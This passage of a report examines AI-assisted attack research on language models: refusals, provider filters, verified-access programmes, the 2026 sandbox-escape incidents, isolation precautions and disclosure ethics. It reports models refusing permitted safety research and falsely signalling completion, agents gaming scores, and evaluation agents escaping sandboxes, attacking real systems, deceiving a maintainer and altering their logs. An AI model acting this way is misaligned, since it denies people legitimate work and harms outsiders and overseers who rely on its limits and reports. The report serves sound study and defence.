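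They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Refusals depended mostly on the purpose of the research. The two newer Claude models were far more likely to refuse to reduce self-preservation or whistleblowing than to refuse to improve a model's mathematics. They sometimes said that the behaviour was worth keeping, that a model should not take part in its own training, or that the task needed human approval. Whether the task concerned the model itself or a different one made no overall difference.

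AISI's researchers also ran into refusals twice in their own work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text because the text described the test scenarios. In the other, a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the project mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

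When these models worked without a user, both often signalled that a task was complete without having attempted it, and sometimes did the work only after two or three automatic reminders. An autoresearch loop that checks only for the completion signal could record such a refusal as a completed task.

Newer Claude models seem much less likely to refuse. In UK AISI's April 2026 update, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, refusals were close to zero for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 across an expanded suite of 297 scenarios. All the models could distinguish these scenarios from real use when asked to, which may have affected their behavior. The tests also cast the model as a research agent inside an AI company, so the near-zero figure may not apply when an unknown outsider requests attack code.

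### Filters outside the model

A provider's filters can block a request even when the model would have answered it. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* divided blocked work into two groups. Work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked, and users could not apply for an adjustment through the ordinary form. The second group was work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing offensive tools, and defenders could apply to have those blocks relaxed.

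*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one of these blocks. In April 2026 Helton asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares a change. Helton received an error message stating that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, followed by a link to an application form. A user can sometimes explain a project's purpose to a model that has refused, as the AISI researcher did, but can't reason with an error message. Anthropic's policy states that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

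OpenAI also filters security requests to its commercial models, but it lists threat modelling, secure code review and patching among the uses of its models with standard safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) therefore probably overstates the filtering when it says the filters block most cybersecurity prompts.

These filters may affect attack research on AI models unevenly. Code that searches for an input to a downloaded model looks much like other machine-learning code. But the test set contains harmful requests, and an agent that reads or prints them could set off a filter unrelated to computer security, particularly if the requests concern weapons.

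### Telling a researcher from an attacker

A defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may use the same words as someone who wants to write malware. The assistant has only the text to judge by, and anyone can type "I am a security researcher". An impostor could just as easily have written the file that persuaded Sonnet 4.5 to help AISI.

The problem is worse because most people who ask are presumably honest. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and only 2% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter blocks 90 from attackers and 1,998 from legitimate users. About 96% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter is quite accurate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the attackers' 90 requests would have led to and whether those attackers could get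 the same help elsewhere.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how often AI assistants refuse to help real defenders. The researchers, who work at the AI evaluation company Scale AI, collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

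The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama, the open-weight model, 6.6%. The type of task made a large difference:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (closing off its weak points) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The two groups contained different requests, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Refusals also depended on more than the presence of particular words. The researchers trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827, while one told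 only whether attack terms and claims of authorisation were present scored 0.572.

Claiming authorisation made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned contest, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote the same requests without the claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too. Requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%, but judging by the paper's percentages, there were only about ten of them.

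The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so a complete answer that contained such a warning would count as a refusal. This could substantially affect the rates for hardening and malware analysis, where a useful answer is likely to mention malicious files or dangerous settings. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, compared with 50% for the software. The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. Not every request was purely defensive, either. An assistant could reasonably hesitate over one student's request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train people for a contest.

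The models are also two years old, and providers have since changed their filters and access rules. The study is good evidence that assistants have refused legitimate security work and that stating a purpose helped little. It does not give a current refusal rate, and it did not test requests to attack AI models.

More recent measurements leave much of this gap open. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score best. However, the index deliberately starts with harms that have no legitimate use, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model will treat dual-use work.

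### Verified access

If a provider cannot tell from a request who is asking, it can set up a verified access scheme, in which it checks a user's identity and work in advance and then relaxes some safeguards for that account. OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its set of security products. In August 2026 OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

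An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a suitable paid plan. According to OpenAI, the applicant sets up at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, then passes an identity check and registers the key for Daybreak. Completing these steps does not guarantee approval. An organisation applies through an administrator and may have to describe its security work and how it plans to use the models. Even after approval, the standard safeguards stay on until the organisation's administrator enables access and the user selects it for a request.

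Blue reduces refusals on some models but not on the newest ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three. The two companies' tiers cover broadly similar work:

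| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
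| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

An individual applying for Defense Access supplies an identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and attests to security measures, such as replacing at least every seven days the keys its software uses to reach Claude. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. For Red Team Access, it aims to decide within two weeks and requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

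Anthropic still bans some activity in all three of its tiers, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards on for approved users. Its Cyber Abuse Policy bans dual-use activity that has a malicious purpose, lacks authorisation or exceeds its authorisation. Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on to their own clients, although both have separate arrangements for outside work.

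Approved researchers may also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and OpenAI does not exempt its participants from retention by default. A team working on an unpublished flaw may not want a record of it on another company's servers.

Anthropic may also turn an organisation down. An October 2026 version of its programme page lists several possible reasons: the organisation's main business is not defence, Anthropic can't verify it, the local legal environment could let someone compel access, or the work is mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

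These checks are better evidence than a claim in a prompt, because faking an identity takes effort and a provider can trace misuse to an account. But they do not show what someone will do with the output. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### Whether academic work on model internals qualifies

Anthropic names universities among the organisations that can apply, so a university group could plausibly get Defense Access. But building offensive tools falls under Red Team Access, and the evidence Anthropic requests for that tier is designed for companies' own attack-testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. An in-house team, for example, needs proof of its organisation's security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance. A laboratory that studies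 the internals of downloaded models doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. A doctoral student who applies alone can get only Defense Access.

Both schemes are about computer security, and neither company mentions attacks on AI models in its description. OpenAI also does not mention universities in its description of Daybreak. Anthropic states that its programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a project that tests whether a model blocks requests about biological weapons could still trigger the biology filter. Anthropic's usage policy also still applies in full, so approval for the programme does not include permission to jailbreak Claude.

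Neither scheme's published terms provide a route specifically for academic work on model internals. Many projects may not need one, since computing gradients on a downloaded model is routine in machine learning. A group whose work is blocked would do better to describe the experiment to the provider and get a written answer than to assume that a tier meant for something else covers it.

### The case for refusing and the case against

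Providers can point to real misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since February 2024, including scams, influence operations and malicious cyber activity. It describes attackers using AI to speed up old methods and reports no sign that OpenAI's models had given them new offensive abilities. These findings support monitoring and banning accounts more strongly than they support refusing whole categories of technical work, but the report predates the much stronger models of 2026.

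Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that doctors and engineers rarely use their knowledge to kill because the long training that gives them the knowledge also teaches them professional ethics. AI can give people the same ability without the training, and many of them will not be bound by any profession's norms. A rule that relies on researchers' good conduct does little to restrain such people, which is an argument for building some of the restraint into the assistant.

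Security researchers object that the assistants' restraint is unpredictable and hinders the wrong people. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported their complaints in July, shortly after US export restrictions temporarily removed Claude Fable 5 from general access. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the verified schemes. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models, such as the Chinese GLM family. An anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that outside Anthropic's programme the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

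Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said offensive work is hard to separate from defence because trying to exploit a suspected bug can be how you find out whether it is real and needs fixing. Mark Dowd, a security researcher, objected to private companies deciding on their own what counts as acceptable security work.

Confidentiality is another reason, besides refusals, to use an open-weight model. Paolo Stagno, the technical head of Crowdfense, calls the verified schemes infantilising, but his team would keep its most sensitive work on local models anyway. It uses leading hosted models to work out how existing software functions, and local ones to find vulnerabilities and build exploits, so that no valuable flaw leaks or ends up in training data. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, uses AI only to understand code and write supporting tools. These accounts come from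 a handful of people with strong opinions, so they don't show how many researchers have switched to open-weight models.

Some security companies share the complaint. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to track how often their models refuse legitimate work and to plan for those refusals. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* argues that blanket refusals by hosted models reliably obstruct defenders but stop few determined attackers, who can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Both companies sell security services, but readers can assess the argument about attackers without trusting either company.

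It is strongest where open models are already good enough, as Kimi K2.6 was in most of the Claudini tests. A refusal still stops people who can't run a large open model themselves. There may be many of them, but they are less likely to run a hundred-round search for a new attack method.

Refusing is more useful when a closed model has an ability that no open model has yet. It can delay misuse until open models catch up, and defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare. The delay helps most if defenders can use the model in the meantime, which is the best argument for giving verified users access rather than banning everyone. Providers of hosted models can also see what users are doing and close accounts, as OpenAI did with the networks it found. They lose some of that oversight each time their filters push an honest researcher, or a careless one, onto a local model.

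Blanket refusal therefore seems hard to justify for attack research on downloaded models, at least when the output is a search method and not dangerous content. It is much easier to justify for requests for weapons information or working attacks on other people's systems. Current schemes separate these cases only roughly, because their designers were thinking about software. Researchers who move to a local model avoid the filters but lose the provider's monitoring, so nobody else will notice if their agent attacks something outside the experiment.

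## Keeping attack agents inside the experiment

An attack agent can harm people while the experiment is still running, not just later if somebody misuses a published attack, so even a group that never publishes anything has to prevent this. Much attack research on model internals carries little of this risk, because a group that has downloaded a model's weights can compute gradients and test attack inputs on an offline machine, attacking only its own copy. The danger comes mostly from giving the work to an agent with network access, which can reach people who never agreed to take part.

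In the summer of 2026, two companies and a government institute reported that this had happened to them. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to break into practice targets, and had left off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. None of the incidents came from an academic study of model internals.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, got onto the internet through it and searched for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41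 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly expected the grader to check their method too.

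Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that there had been earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI staff saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its agents. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day.

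That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

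In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

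The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close.

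Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Anthropic's much lower rate of six in 141,006 comes from tests that were mostly meant to be offline.

### What carries over to academic work

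A university group that uses an ordinary commercial assistant starts with more protection. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI reports that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products can reduce their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report, and both companies are assessing their own products. A group that runs an open-weight agent on its own hardware has no such protection unless it builds its own.

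The group's task is also different, since an agent that lowers a loss on a downloaded model has no reason to break into a company. But several of the failures had little to do with hacking. In some, nobody had checked that the network was closed. In others, the agents shared a service with other systems, or had a goal they couldn't reach and no instruction to give up. An autoresearch loop can also get stuck short of its goal. The Claudini agents gamed their scores when progress slowed, and one copied from another over the shared cluster.

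### What to settle before the run

An attack agent's instructions should state which targets are permitted. Anthropic's prompt put no limits on where Claude could look, and the company thinks a clear scope would probably have kept it off the internet. AISI didn't tell its agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that the models' training made this unnecessary. Writing down the scope takes little effort, but agents may not follow it. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised and then took it. The instructions should also tell the agent to stop and report when a task looks impossible. AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

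**Network access.** AISI had published a protocol in August 2025 that divides isolation into the tools an agent may use, its separation from the host machine and its network connections. AISI already restricted the network closely in its other evaluations, and it now requires a reason for granting any internet access. The testing software of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, starts every sandbox with no internet access and lets the researcher add named sites, according to its guide *Isolation Levels*. Whatever the setting, someone should try to connect from inside the sandbox before the run, because Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about what theirs could reach.

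An agent can still reach outside the experiment through a permitted site if that site accepts uploads. Mythos 5 published its package on the public Python registry, the kind of site a laboratory would permit because programmers download packages from it.

**Credentials.** OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for the package service. Agents used it to leave each other messages and later to gain administrator access. Giving each run its own login, with only the permissions it needs, limits the damage and shows which run caused it. The researchers' own passwords and access keys should be stored where the agent can't read them.

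Two of the incidents are also reasons for a **spending limit**. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account, and all of them failed. At OpenAI, the agents behind most of the activity had used an extremely large amount of computation on reasoning. A cap on money, tokens and running time ends a run that has continued long after it could produce anything useful, though it won't make an agent behave well.

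**Logging.** Happe and colleagues recommend that tool-makers build in logs so that people can reconstruct an agent's actions. Someone also has to review the logs in time to act. AISI's unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but its general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 28. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning as it works, but they were not running on the tests that went wrong. The company calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records, so logs should be stored where the agent cannot write to them.

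The decision of June 27 shows why it needs to be settled in advance who can stop a run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also setting out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. A research group can adopt the same rule by naming two people and providing a phone number, provided that at least one of the two is awake while the agent is working.

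**Whom to notify.** Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and wrote to the affected organisations on July 27. Two had noticed nothing, and Anthropic hadn't reached the third by July 30. AISI told GitHub, where its agent had posted the code. They worked together to remove what the agent had left and warn the users involved. A university group would also need to tell the people who run its cluster and probably the agent's provider, which may be able to see whether other customers have the same problem.

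### An example on a shared cluster

Suppose a university group wants to use a hosted commercial model as an agent that searches for attacks on a downloaded open-weight model. The experiments run on the university's cluster, which the group shares with dozens of others.

The downloaded model needs no outside connection, but the agent has to exchange messages with its provider. In METR's arrangement, a controlling program outside the sandbox exchanges those messages and passes the agent's commands into the sandbox, which has no internet access. The group can then review, one at a time, the remaining ways the agent could reach other people.

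| Route | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The job's internet connection | The agent contacts or attacks a stranger's system | Block it; load weights, papers and packages beforehand |
| A package service shared by the cluster | The agent gets online through it or disables it for everyone | Copy the packages into the sandbox and cut off the service |
| Shared storage and job queue | The agent reads, alters or crowds out other groups' work | A separate account, one folder and a cap on GPUs |
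| The GPU machine | Code takes over the operating system and reaches other users' jobs | Reserve the whole machine |
| The provider's own web tools | The provider's servers go online on the agent's behalf | Switch these tools off |
| Access keys and payment details | The agent uploads files or buys services in someone's name | Keep keys outside the sandbox and set a spending cap |
| Results | A working attack leaves the cluster before anyone has read it | A person checks everything that goes out |

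METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern web search or code execution on the model provider's computers, and advises researchers to treat enabling these tools as granting network access.

GPUs are harder to deal with because METR's stronger sandboxes, which put a barrier between the agent's code and the core of the machine's operating system, can't give that code access to a GPU. White-box attacks on large models need GPUs, so the agent's code runs in an ordinary container with a weaker barrier. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval of actions, or by using dedicated machines. Reserving one machine for a few days will usually be more practical than having a student approve every command in a hundred-round search.

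Happe and colleagues ask for human oversight of agents outside contained test-beds. This is consistent with letting the agent work through its rounds unattended inside the sandbox while a person decides on anything that crosses the boundary. The group should first do one short run, as METR advises, and check what the sandbox can reach.

Closing the network limits the research an agent can use. One Claudini agent found a useful published method online, but an agent with no internet access would depend on the papers the group had thought to include. A person can fetch other papers when the agent requests them, which is slower but also keeps out prompt injections. Happe and colleagues warn that such injections could turn an agent against somebody else's system.

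### Who answers for an action nobody requested

OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Happe and colleagues compare the user of an agent to someone who delegates work to another person and remains responsible for what that person foreseeably does. On this view, the user can never shift all responsibility to the model's provider or the tool's maker, as long as neither has hidden something malicious in the product.

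Happe and colleagues also discuss a broader principle from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which everyone who causally contributed to an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. In a university experiment, that could include the researchers, the makers of the model and the people who configured the cluster. Happe and colleagues see a difficulty when the harm was unforeseeable. For example, a tool-maker may build sound safeguards, and a user may then plug in a newer model that gets past them. The tool-maker contributed to the result, but blaming them means judging them by knowledge they could not have had.

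The organisations involved emphasise different causes. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, although it also faults how far Mythos 5 went. It says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from Anthropic's partner Irregular, traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what happened and that it was slow to revisit an old judgement about internet access. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the models' misaligned behaviour, but also cites missing safeguards and its own slow response.

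These accounts all come from organisations with a stake in the outcome, and outside review has been limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the sightings in May and the June 27 decision to let the run continue, the events that bear most directly on what people at OpenAI should have done.

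The argument that a research group could not have foreseen its agent's actions is now weak. Anyone who starts an agent on an attack project after July 2026 can know that agents sometimes leave their assigned task, use other people's systems and continue after recognising that those systems are real. The researcher who sets the goal and grants the permissions should therefore be the first to answer for the result. Others share the responsibility if they controlled something the researcher relied on, such as a cluster operator who wrongly confirmed that a machine was offline. Legal liability for an intrusion is a separate question.

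## Deciding whether to publish an attack and how much to release

Researchers who finish an attack project have to decide whether to publish the method, the inputs that worked or only the results. Most current thinking about this choice goes back to a 2019 argument over a language model that would now seem very weak.

### The GPT-2 debate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually coherent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it maliciously to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it withheld the full version and released a much smaller model "as an experiment in responsible disclosure" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

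In May OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-2, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and watch what people did with them. The first version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. By August the company had released a version with 774 million parameters, half as many as the full model. It planned to release the full 1,558-million-parameter model a few months later, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that misuse or a research partner's findings could change this. OpenAI released the full model that November.

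Other researchers thought the delay was pointless or harmful. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code because they thought defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness.

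Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments hold for AI.

### Who gains more from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would know if researchers published nothing. Attackers might discover the attack themselves, learn it from each other, or read about it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers not to count the last possibility, because every group could use it as an excuse to publish. Each group should instead choose the rule it would want the whole field to follow.

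Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A paper may contain everything they need, or it may leave out months of work. The people who gain most are in the middle of the range of ability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable people can't apply the knowledge, and more capable ones would probably have found it anyway. Even a paper about a defence can help attackers if it shows them what to avoid. When Grover's makers used their own detector to filter Grover's articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect.

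Defenders also gain little from a paper about an attack they already know about. If the attack is new to them, the benefit depends on how many more people will start working on a fix and whether one exists. Some weaknesses can be fixed with a small change, while others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, but some attacks will get past any defence.

A solution also has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

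These tests usually favor publishing software flaws. The flaws are often easy to find, so attackers may discover them anyway, and the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a complete case for secrecy. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched the way software can. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

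That reason applies less well to attacks on AI models, because a model's developer may be able to address the weakness. But a model is harder to repair than ordinary software. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that a flaw may be inherent in the model or need prohibitively expensive retraining. Attack research therefore falls between the two cases, with hosted models closer to the website and open-weight models closer to the locks.

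### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these factors interact. Suppose an attack would cause harm H if attackers had it and nobody had a fix. Let p be the chance that attackers find it without the publication. Let r be the share of the harm that a fix would prevent after publication, which depends on how good the fix is and how many people install it. Then

benefit to defenders = p × r × H

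added misuse = (1 − p) × (1 − r) × H

and the benefit minus the added misuse comes to

net value = (p + r − 1) × H.

Publishing an attack prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have had the attack (probability p) and the fix stops them (probability r). It adds misuse if attackers would not have found the attack and the fix doesn't stop them. On these assumptions, publishing reduces harm if p and r add up to more than 1.

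The numbers below are invented, with H set at 100 units. The fix prevents 80% of the harm on a hosted model and 20% on an open-weight model, where many people keep using old copies.

| Chance that attackers find it anyway | Hosted model: benefit − added misuse | Open-weight model: benefit − added misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 − 18 = −10 | 2 − 72 = −70 |
| 50% | 40 − 10 = +30 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| 90% | 72 − 2 = +70 | 18 − 8 = +10 |

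Publishing the attack is worthwhile for the hosted model unless attackers are unlikely to find it themselves, but for the open-weight model publishing does harm unless they are almost certain to find it.

The calculation assumes that everyone who wants to misuse the attack can do so once it is public. If only a quarter of the people who learn of it from the paper have the skill and hardware to use it, the added misuse in the middle row for the open-weight model falls from 40 to 10, and the net value rises from −30 to zero. The form of a release matters so much because it affects how many of these people can carry out the attack.

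It also compares publication only with complete silence, leaving out the option of telling the developer privately. In the middle row for the hosted model, expected harm is 50 with silence and 20 with publication. It would be 10 with a private report that led to the same fix, because only attackers who had found the attack themselves would have it. The possibility of a patch is therefore mainly an argument for telling the developer. Telling the public as well has to be justified by the benefit to people a private report wouldn't reach, such as the makers of similar models, the businesses that use them and researchers who design defences. This benefit can be large for a new attack method, because researchers need strong attacks to test defences.

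The hardest number to estimate is p. Autoresearch has probably raised it for attacks that an agent can find by trying to improve a score. Two of the Claudini agents arrived at the same algorithm independently, and one of them was an open-weight model that anyone could run. But both agents started with a collection of published attacks, so their success depended partly on earlier decisions to publish. Each release makes attackers more likely to find the next attack even if it isn't published, which is a good reason to consider the whole field, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. Considering the whole field doesn't help a single team much, though, because nobody can withdraw the attacks that are already public.

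### Claudini's case for release

*Claudini* released all the attack methods its agents discovered, along with the code for evaluating them. The paper acknowledges that malicious actors could use the work but considers the potential for high-risk misuse limited. It argues that the results do not make jailbreaks dramatically stronger, that the methods need gradient access, that the vulnerabilities exist regardless, and that keeping them quiet helps only attackers who would find them anyway.

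The claim about strength is reasonable but depends on who is affected. An attacker who could try several requests could already use older methods to get something past the open-weight filter the team attacked. But for a business that relies on the filter, the best new method cuts the share of attacks the filter stops from about half to a fifth. The claim may also become outdated, because anyone can run a published search loop with a newer model than its makers had. Happe and colleagues observe that researchers who build hacking agents often say their prototypes are too weak for real misuse, and that this argument has become less convincing as models have improved.

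The need for gradient access protects closed models, at least from direct use of the methods. For open-weight models, the team could have made the stronger argument that someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can fine-tune the safeguards away, so a better search for attack inputs adds little.

But that argument fails for the filter in the team's experiment. After a business downloads the filter and places it in front of its service, an attacker can download the same filter, search for inputs that get past it, and send them to that service. Fine-tuning would not help the attacker, because it changes only their own copy, but the new methods might. Whether the inputs would work depends on how the business has set up the filter, and the experiments did not include a real service. The same problem arises with prompt injection when the application under attack runs an open-weight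 model.

The team released algorithms for exploiting the vulnerabilities, and those algorithms did not exist before the paper, even though the vulnerabilities did. How long a weakness has existed is also little evidence of who would have found it. The claim about silence is true only if every attacker who matters would have made the discovery. It leaves out people who could run the released code but would not have set up the search, and the option of telling developers privately.

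The team's own experiments are the best evidence against its case, because the agents did far better with a library of published attacks than with a single method and the internet. By publishing its methods and evaluation code, the team has probably made the next search easier for anyone who tries it.

The release also makes defences easier to test. The team argues that new defences should have to survive attacks found by autoresearch, and it asks people who propose new attacks to compare them with well-tuned versions of old ones. Few laboratories would do either if they first had to rebuild 33 methods from papers.

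On balance the release seems defensible, mainly because researchers have tested defences so poorly and because people who want harmful answers from a downloaded model have easier ways to get them. These reasons are stronger than the claim that attackers would find everything anyway. A fuller case would have estimated how many services rely on the filter and what they could do if attackers used the new methods.

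### Consent to attack a downloaded model

Anyone who tests a website or a cloud service is expected to get the owner's permission. Lent and colleagues explain that security researchers do not usually need consent to test software that runs on their own machines, even when the tests break its licence terms. The security community accepts such work as long as the researchers put public safety first and minimise harm. On this view, a university group that attacks its own copy of an open-weight model does not need the developer's consent, though whether the licence permits the attack is a legal question.

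The group may still need to consider the people described in a model's training data, because some attacks recover private information about them and they have not consented. Lent and colleagues cite a team that avoided this problem by planting invented personal details in the training data and trying to recover those.

Attackers already use languages with little training data to get past safeguards, so researchers have good reason to test attacks in them. But some people who work on these languages expect researchers to involve the speakers, who may object if outsiders treat their language merely as a way to break a model. Waiting for the speakers' agreement, though, could leave them exposed for longer. Lent and colleagues recommend working with representatives of the community but do not suggest that one person could consent for everyone who speaks a language.

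A research group that has permission to run an experiment still has to decide whether to publish it. Thousands of people may be running the same weights, and an attack that was harmless on the group's own machine can affect all of them once it is public.

### Whether to withhold findings about model internals

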